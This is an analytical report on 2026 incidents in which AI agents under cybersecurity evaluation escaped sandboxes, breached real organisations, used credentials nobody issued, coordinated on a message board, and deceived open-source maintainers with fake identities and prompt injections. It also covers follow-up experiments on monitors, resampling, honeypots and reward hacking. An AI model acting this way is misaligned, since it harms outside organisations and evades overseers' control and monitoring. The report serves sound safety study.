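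The agents were also willing to fail if it helped the group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments and told others to recruit agents with little budget left. The recruits ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. One recruit decided to go ahead even though it still had a very large budget and worried that it was giving up its chance. Testing a single agent alone in its sandbox could not have revealed this behavior.

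### Agents that refused

Some agents refused to take part. One read on the board that others were running code on Hugging Face's servers and reasoned, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Another concluded that it was looking at malicious activity and stayed away. According to OpenAI, a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

Other agents went further before setting a limit. One had found a way to send email from the application it had broken into, and it asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent, the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied.

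Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many knew that the attack was outside their scope, but this did little to stop them. One noted that it was out of scope, added that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and continued. So if a test had asked this model whether it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, the model would probably have answered correctly.

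No agent told a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one.

The investigators outline the agents' instructions, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left the actual prompt out of its report. Without it, outsiders cannot tell exactly what OpenAI told the agents about other people's systems, or judge whether a plain ban on touching those systems would have made a difference.

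### What was missing

OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The models also ran without two protections from OpenAI's coding product, which gives the model standing instructions to stay within bounds and offers a setting in which a second model reviews risky actions before the harness carries them out. OpenAI later found that its production harness and instructions make this kind of behaviour much rarer.

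The first of these omissions may have been necessary for the measurement, but OpenAI could still have monitored the agents. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. They covered many of its frontier training runs and most use of coding agents by its staff, but not these evaluations, in which it had asked agents to hack.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI improved the monitors for its review with the incident in mind, and a monitor usually does better on a case its makers have studied than on a new one. The method also depends on models continuing to reason openly. Fortune (2026) notes research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not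 always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

An earlier alert would also have needed somebody to act on it. In late May a team saw the message board and the internet use. On 27 June the staff on call saw both the board and the route through the network, and let the evaluation continue. On 5 July the responders saw that somebody had taken over the store. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. That is clear for the June alert even without much hindsight, because the responders had the right explanation but no rule requiring them to stop agents that behaved like this.

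### The two pauses

After immediately halting research runs with code or internet tools, OpenAI restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It shut down the research model and its derivatives on 25 July.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

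The intrusion was one of two reasons for this slowdown. The other was Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity, which OpenAI had disclosed on 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI might have slowed down because of that possible rating even without the intrusion, so the August slowdown is weak evidence of how the company responds to an incident alone.

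The second pause is better evidence. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported this in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training had continued when agents got online in May, so the September pause marks a real change in how seriously OpenAI takes such an event. The model had also got through a barrier that OpenAI spent much of August strengthening.

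Models have kept trying to get around restrictions and graders. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that looked for another way onto the internet when its sandbox's normal connection failed. Another model tried to trick AI graders with fake notes. Both cases resemble the behaviour behind the July incident, in which agents that met an obstacle either went round it or tried to deceive their graders.

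### Was this a failure of testing before access?

The intrusion is arguably weak evidence about whether released models are tested enough. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so no release test passed it by mistake. The agents gained internet access without OpenAI granting it. They were working without the protections that customers get, on a benchmark full of impossible tasks, with unusually large budgets. OpenAI calls this an outlier produced by a rare combination of events. A company deciding whether to give a released model the password to its accounting system can learn only a little from it.

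Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face, ran code on a server there and copied private data into a public dataset. Sol had been through OpenAI's pre-release training, and only its outer safeguards were reduced. Its agents made up about 5% of those in the attack, but that share also depends on how many Sol agents OpenAI had launched, so it is not evidence that Sol was less likely to join in. The attack shows that Sol's training alone was not enough to keep every agent within its scope, which matters to any customer whose harness is weaker than OpenAI's own.

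The argument that the model was never meant for release also counts against OpenAI's testing process, because no pre-deployment test was due for a model that would not move to wider use. Only a small number of researchers used it, but it could run code and reach a service connected to the internet. That access was enough to cause harm outside the company, even after OpenAI had removed the shared credential. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model either.

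A check of the training records before the July evaluation could have found the cheating, the secret messages and the unauthorised internet use. OpenAI's monitors detected all of these when it ran them on the records, but it did so only after the intrusion. A separate propensity evaluation might have caught less, because the behaviour depended on the impossible goal, the days of extra time and the hundreds of other agents, and a short test of one agent on a solvable task would have included none of these.

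OpenAI had tested the sandbox too. The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package store, which even its maker hadn't known about. Ordinary security testing can show that a sandbox holds against the attacks its testers think of. A hacking evaluation is meant to test whether a new model can find better attacks, so nobody knows beforehand how strong the sandbox needs to be.

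## Case reports: tests at Anthropic, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever reached real systems during a test. It began the check on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made them public on 30 July. By then Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A fourth incident came to light in August.

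All four happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not have to attack its sandbox to get online. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In each run, a single agent worked for about 10 to 34 hours.

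### Four models, seven runs

Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the seven runs. Its task was to break into a made-up company's chat application and find the name of a user. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the practice system without success, then found and attacked a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the website was real, but reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. It downloaded user records, read private data and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

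Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its practice target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Early in the run it reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the date as 2026, and never seriously reconsidered. It spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. When 15 outside systems installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic believes the systems all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The run ended when the session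 timed out, while the model was preparing another package.

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the task, and the model searched for it. Unlike Mythos 5, it tested whether the internet it could see was real, but concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets, took some neighbouring systems for other competitors' practice machines, and broke into one. Much later it saw the name of a company it recognised, declared the system out of scope and stopped its attack.

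The last case occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally broke its practice target, determined that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it explored its surroundings, found an outsider's machine and used a password it found there to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. Almost throughout, it assumed that the machine was part of the exercise.

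Anthropic is least worried by this incident, because the model had tried to stop. A working way to quit might well have prevented it. The same may be true of the research model, which readily abandoned the task in later replays when Anthropic offered it a way out without penalty.

### Searching the records

For its July review, Anthropic looked at 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It had used AI agents to select the runs, to save time, and the agents missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic found the missing transcripts, including the one from the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR to review.

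Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

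That is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no fifth case as bad as these. The search found all the known cases, including the one the first review missed. But Anthropic built the search after learning what such cases look like, and used a Claude model to assess the behaviour of other Claude models. The search also does not rule out milder cases.

The delay is harder to excuse. Anthropic runs these evaluations regularly before it releases a model, and it had a record of an early Opus 4.6 entering a stranger's computer about seven months before anybody read it. In a test of hacking ability, a model that attacks the wrong company and never finds the flag can look like an ordinary failure unless somebody reads the transcript. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking the internet connection beforehand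 would have helped.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models they were offline, so they arguably had reason to treat whatever they found as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

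This explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because that model had identified its target as real. By September, Anthropic had decided it didn't fully fit the other models either. Anthropic still blamed the misconfiguration, but it now also described two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

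The best evidence of bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 what the model's tools had returned during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that the system was real after only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the real internet, but it rarely did so during a task that it could justify only if the internet was fake.

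Anthropic also replayed edited parts of the transcripts. Mythos 5 seldom changed course when given stronger signs that a system was real, but it did when told outright that the system was live. Replays of the research model suggested that it had stopped by luck.

A more charitable explanation, which Anthropic itself raises, is that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may assume it is in one. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The organisations that Claude broke into would have suffered the same damage whatever Claude believed.

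Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tried one of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts after a run, on this incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation had misled it. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

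### What the pre-release tests missed

Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its system cards had described milder cases, such as an earlier model searching for users' credentials. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

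One earlier test result did point to the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting that it was blocked. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released this version, which staff found much more usable. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, and says this probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

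In this case, Anthropic had run propensity evaluations on both versions before choosing one. The tests were too imprecise, or too unlike the conditions of the incident, for a small drop in score to outweigh a clear staff preference.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to hack anything and its safeguards are on. It tested those safeguards on the first three incidents. The classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three. Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews each action before the harness carries it out. That classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

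These results are reassuring about hacking, at least when the safeguards are on. They are weaker evidence about an office assistant that uses a colleague's password to finish a task, because that may not look like an attack. In Anthropic's later simulations, several of its models also crossed clear boundaries in ordinary software work.

### Irregular's other customers

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also got online in its environment. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and that the model broke into the real website through a basic weakness. The model then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

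Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the test, which asked whether a model could help a malicious employee get access to a company's sensitive data. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but it missed this domain, which was not widely known. The instructions included the addresses of the practice systems, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed there. Things went wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

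Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, and each assessment involves at least thousands of simulations, too many for people to read in that time. Irregular adds that automated monitoring is difficult because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously, so ordinary security tools flag permitted actions too. This makes individual attacks hard to judge, but it is less of an excuse in a test that should have been offline, where any contact with a public address is a warning sign. Anthropic's later search started from such signs.

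Irregular says the incident shows nothing particularly notable about any one model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. This is convincing about the models' ability, but it does not explain why several of them attacked a site that nobody had asked them to attack. Irregular also traces the problem to a single scenario. That matches the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic's other three incidents took place in different challenges in the same environment.

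A spokesperson for Meta, another affected customer, confirmed on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The model had "exploited a security vulnerability" at another company. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said it had changed the company's internal systems. Meta had released the model the month before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, questioning Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

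### Deliberate access at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference probably reflects something about the models, but the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had built their message board in a similar way.

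A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. While searching the internet for words related to its task, it found a public software project and apparently took it for part of the exercise. It then tried to get malicious code into the project. It researched the people who maintain the code, wrote to them under false identities and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also planted prompt injections aimed at AI coding tools.

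People outside AISI stopped the code from being accepted. One member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned others that it was malware. The agent replied that its code was harmless and used its second account to support the claim. Willison describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that summarises the agent's reasoning, including its plan to delay the second post by a few minutes so that the two would not look coordinated. A maintainer refused the code.

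AISI noticed the activity separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The timeline of the main run covers 34.5 hours. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, although the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where the member of the public had opened the agent's code. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

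AISI names several causes:

- The agent was persistent, and nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and faulty prompts in some runs led the agent to believe that it had no solution within scope.
- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- General security monitoring caught the activity late, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

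The faulty prompts explain only part of this, since agents in some other runs misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But it did not explain what they could use the internet for. The agent that deceived the maintainers acted outside its intended scope, but AISI had not written a rule against what it did.

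Sol's two actions were less serious. In the first, it reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the second, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup didn't work. AISI had not authorised either action, and the task didn't require either.

It remains unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI describes its evidence on this as mixed.

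### A disputed case and a clean scan

The report about Kimi K3 came from Frontier Security, a US company, rather than from the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. Frontier Security was testing the model in an environment developed by AISI. Kimi K3 got online and cheated by finding the benchmark's answers on GitHub, but it did not attack anybody. Frontier Security blames the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blames Frontier Security's configuration, according to Callahan (2026), *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*. Both may be right, as in Anthropic's incidents.

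METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's first scan missed a case, so METR's result is encouraging but provisional.

### The incidents compared

The table covers incidents during tests and leaves out those during training. The "Safeguards" column does not count the models' own safety training.

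| Incident | Internet access intended | Scope stated | Task solvable | Safeguards on | Live monitoring | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | No | Method restricted; full prompt unpublished | Many tasks probably not | No | General security alerts only | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | No | No | Not after the agent broke its target | No | No | Anthropic, about seven months later |
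| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 (four runs) | No | No | Unreported | No | No | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No | No | Unclear | No | No | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic found the run in July |
| Anthropic, research model | No | No | Not after the target shut down | No | No | Anthropic, in its July review |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | No | Target's addresses given | Unreported | Reduced | None that caught it | Irregular |
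| Meta model at Irregular | No | Target's addresses given | Unreported | Unreported | None that caught it | Irregular |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Yes | Partly | Yes, but some prompts suggested otherwise | No | General security monitoring only | AISI; a member of the public |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | No; cause disputed | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Frontier Security |

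In at least four of the nine incidents, some agents could not complete their task or had reason to think they could not. That fits OpenAI's finding that unsolved tasks dominated its agents' message board. It does not prove that impossible tasks cause overreach, because nobody has published how often agents give up on such tasks and stay within scope.

General security monitoring helped stop the agents at AISI and, much later, at OpenAI. No published account credits a monitor designed to watch the test itself. Outsiders noticed part of the activity in three cases, and in two of those they acted without knowing that it came from an AI test.

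In seven of the nine incidents, agents took, used or created credentials that nobody had issued to them. The other two involved Meta's and Moonshot's models, and less is known about them. OpenAI's agents collected Hugging Face users' credentials. The early version of Opus 4.6 found a password in a file, and Mythos 5 received a security firm's credentials from its scanner. At AISI, agents registered new accounts and passed them on to others.

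Least privilege covers only the credentials a company gives an agent, not those the agent finds or creates. A test that checks only how an agent uses the accounts it is given would miss this behaviour. Testers would also have to leave unauthorised credentials within the agent's reach and check whether it uses them.

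## Experiments on whether agents stay within what they were authorised to do

A propensity evaluation gives an agent a task and a tempting action outside its scope, then counts how often the agent takes that action. For example, the invoice assistant could be asked to download a bill that requires a login, with a colleague's password in an old email the assistant can read. The tester runs this test a few hundred times in a simulated office and counts the runs in which the assistant uses the password.

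Small choices in the test's design can change that count a lot. The tester decides whether the assistant has an honest way to finish, such as asking the employee for help, and whether its instructions mention other people's passwords. The tester also decides whether reading the email counts, or only logging in. A single rate therefore means little by itself. Testers learn more by changing one thing, such as the model or the instructions, and measuring how much the rate changes.

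The forbidden action should also be easy. If the assistant had to crack an encrypted file to get the password, a weak model would score well only because it couldn't crack the file.

### Simulating the summer's incidents

Anthropic built three such tests after the July incidents. In each, another language model, called the auditor, simulates the tested model's environment and steers events to bring out bad behaviour.

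In the first test, a capture-the-flag task was misconfigured so that a model could get the flag only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious software, faking an identity or deceiving a person. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

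The second test gives the model ordinary software tasks that it cannot finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face intrusion and includes a message board with notes from other agents. Anthropic made the attacks in the third test easy so that it would measure willingness rather than skill.

The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

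| Model | Severe harm in the hacking task | Attempts to leave the sandbox in software work | Attacks on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | Unreported | Unreported | 38% |

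Mythos 5 did far worse than any other model in the hacking task. Anthropic also describes it as the worst of its public models across all the simulations, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often. The two newest models in the table did much better than Mythos 5, but they did severe harm more often than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 has the best score in the second test and one of the worse scores in the first, so neither score could safely be used to predict the other.

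Anthropic is cautious about the exact rates and how the models rank. The auditor keeps pushing for bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce less of it. The company also doesn't know how often real users create these conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions.

In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model correctly believed that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm when they reached it.

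Mythos 5 used the excuse that its environment was fake even on the real internet, so a model that harmlessly attacks a company it recognises as fake may not leave a real one alone. Mythos 5 had also used this excuse in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. In one, it needed to buy a ticket and had no card, so it paid with a colleague's, reasoning that this was only a sandbox. Anthropic found that the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts this way in about 0.025% of its training episodes. These acts included guessing passwords and resetting the passwords of other accounts, which an office assistant with real credentials could also do.

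### Restarting a transcript before the mistake

Resampling can help explain why a model misbehaved, which simulations leave open. Researchers cut off the transcript of a real incident just before a decision and let the model continue from there many times. Then they edit what the model has just read and repeat the process. If the model now attacks less often, the edit is the likely reason. When a continuation lasts several steps, another model generates the tools' replies.

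Anthropic used this method to find out what would have stopped Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company while believing it was part of its exercise. The model engaged with the company's systems in about 69% of continuations from the unedited transcript. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's own system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was read-only. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

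Opus 4.7 respected a lack of permission when something pointed it out, but it almost never raised the matter itself. It questioned who owned the site or whether it was allowed to be there in the reasoning of only 1.5% of reruns.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to commit to publishing malicious software. Evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with publishing stayed at about 45%. Only telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of continuations.

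Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that it could touch only the systems named in its task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped 90% of the time. That fell to 55% when the model had taken one step of its own work after the reminder, and to 40% after three steps. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

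Timing also mattered for the internal research model. Soon after its practice target had shut down, it accepted a penalty-free way out every time. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it accepted within ten steps only 40% of the time. When restarted from the point where it had originally recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again in 5.5% of continuations.

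Anthropic also interrupted the models to ask them questions, and the answers poorly predicted what the models did. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model indicated that it would not proceed against a target it knew was real. It carried on with its task in 210 of those 225 cases, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. An interview before deployment could therefore produce either answer about authorisation, depending on the follow-up questions.

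Models can also continue a transcript that another model began. Opus 5 declined the next harmful step every time in Mythos 5's transcript, about half the time in Opus 4.7's, and almost never in the research model's. Mythos 5.1 varied less, declining roughly 75% to 85% of the time in all three. These figures compare models at a single step, after another model has already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often Opus 5 would have got into that position by itself.

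### Bait outside a weakened sandbox

Most agents are never given hacking exercises, so results from routine work matter more to their users. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish the task.

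*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes a honeypot system that tests models in 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait can be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. A task may be urgent or involve a search, but no task tells or allows the model to leave the sandbox. The models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and a stronger sandbox around the weak one protects real systems.

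Siren measures how often a model reaches or tries to reach outside, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often it does so without reasonable justification. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

The same behaviour can look rare or common depending on what is counted. The lowest figure is fair to the models, since some uses of an outside file may be innocent. But a hospital or a bank might care more about the highest figure, because an agent that merely opens the wrong patient's file has already done harm.

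Unjustified use fell from 25.8% to 1.6% or less, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic has not fully worked out the cause, but its researchers think training examples about respecting boundaries may have helped.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes Siren as one of the checks every new Claude model must pass before release. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe a looser role, in which Anthropic runs the test before deployment to identify worrying behaviour and decide what to address.

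### What instructions and a harness can change

Siren also tested some simple remedies. Anthropic first added a description of the sandbox to the model's standing instructions, stated what was off limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission for something. 杨 reports that this cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, and to about 2% or less for the newest models. Anthropic then added the automatic mode that Claude Code uses and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. With all three remedies, unjustified use fell to zero for five of the models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

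This seems to conflict with the Mythos 5 result, in which the model stopped following a reminder within a few steps. The difference may be that Siren had its instructions from the start of a routine task, whereas Mythos 5 got the reminder in the middle of an attack already under way. If so, clear rules work best before an agent has committed to a plan, and a company should not count on them to stop an agent that has already committed to one.

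OpenAI found an even larger effect. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it uses for testing research models with the harness and standing instructions of Codex. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could cut the rate by more than 99%. OpenAI's shorter account reports the same drop but attributes it to the harness and instructions of ChatGPT.

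This is good news for OpenAI's customers, and it supports the company's argument that the July agents behaved worse than its products would. But OpenAI says only that the rate "can" drop this far, and it gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. If 10% of agents had originally attacked something outside their scope, a 100-fold drop would leave one in 1,000, or 50 out of 50,000 agents. Even a few could matter, because in July one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others.

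OpenAI also changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. That matters to a company that connects the same model to its own harness, because it could easily copy a paragraph of instructions but not the rest of OpenAI's product.

### Training a model to cheat

OpenAI suspects that faulty rewards in training contributed to the July intrusion. Anthropic tested the same idea by deliberately training a model, Hacker-Opus, on faulty tasks (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). Anthropic chose 80 of its own training environments that earlier models had exploited or that its quality reviews had found exploitable.

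In simulations based on the summer's incidents, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, Anthropic told the model that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was in scope. The model still attacked an outside target, although it had described the target as real. Before its extra training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack.

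That before-and-after comparison is better evidence about causes than anything OpenAI could reconstruct from its records, but on its own it could not rule out that more training of any kind makes models reckless. Anthropic's public models provide some evidence against this. They have also had extensive reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that Anthropic had tried to clean up, and none of them behaved as badly in the same simulations.

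However, all 80 environments were open to cheating, which is an unusually high proportion. When Anthropic reviewed its normal mix of training environments in the spring, it flagged just over 10% for problems of any kind, including broken tasks. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and describe reward hacking as a plausible risk factor in the incidents.

The idea has some earlier support. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's training environments became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI followed this up outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and published their code so that others could check it.

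The most worrying result for testers is that Hacker-Opus looked aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues say the model would have been very hard to expose with ordinary behavioural tests. A developer that ran only those tests could have found no problems and given the model a company's credentials.

Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic went back to a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it on a wider range of alignment tasks. It then used a model to score each version's biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The midway version had a median score of 6, the released Mythos 5 had 4, and the version trained on the wider range of tasks had 2. Because a model assigned the scores, the differences between versions are more reliable than the scores themselves.

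### Cheating that nobody planned

The experiments described so far deliberately tempted models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* instead examines what models did in ordinary tests of their hacking ability, where nobody had prompted them to cheat. AISI defines cheating as achieving a task's goal through an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. It used a language model to check the full record of each run for attempted cheating.

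Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer. In one task that was accidentally impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

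AISI measured how often the monitor missed cases that people had already identified, and treats its rates as lower bounds. It found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, which suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. This is mildly encouraging, because overreach need not grow with every new model. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats, and can cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

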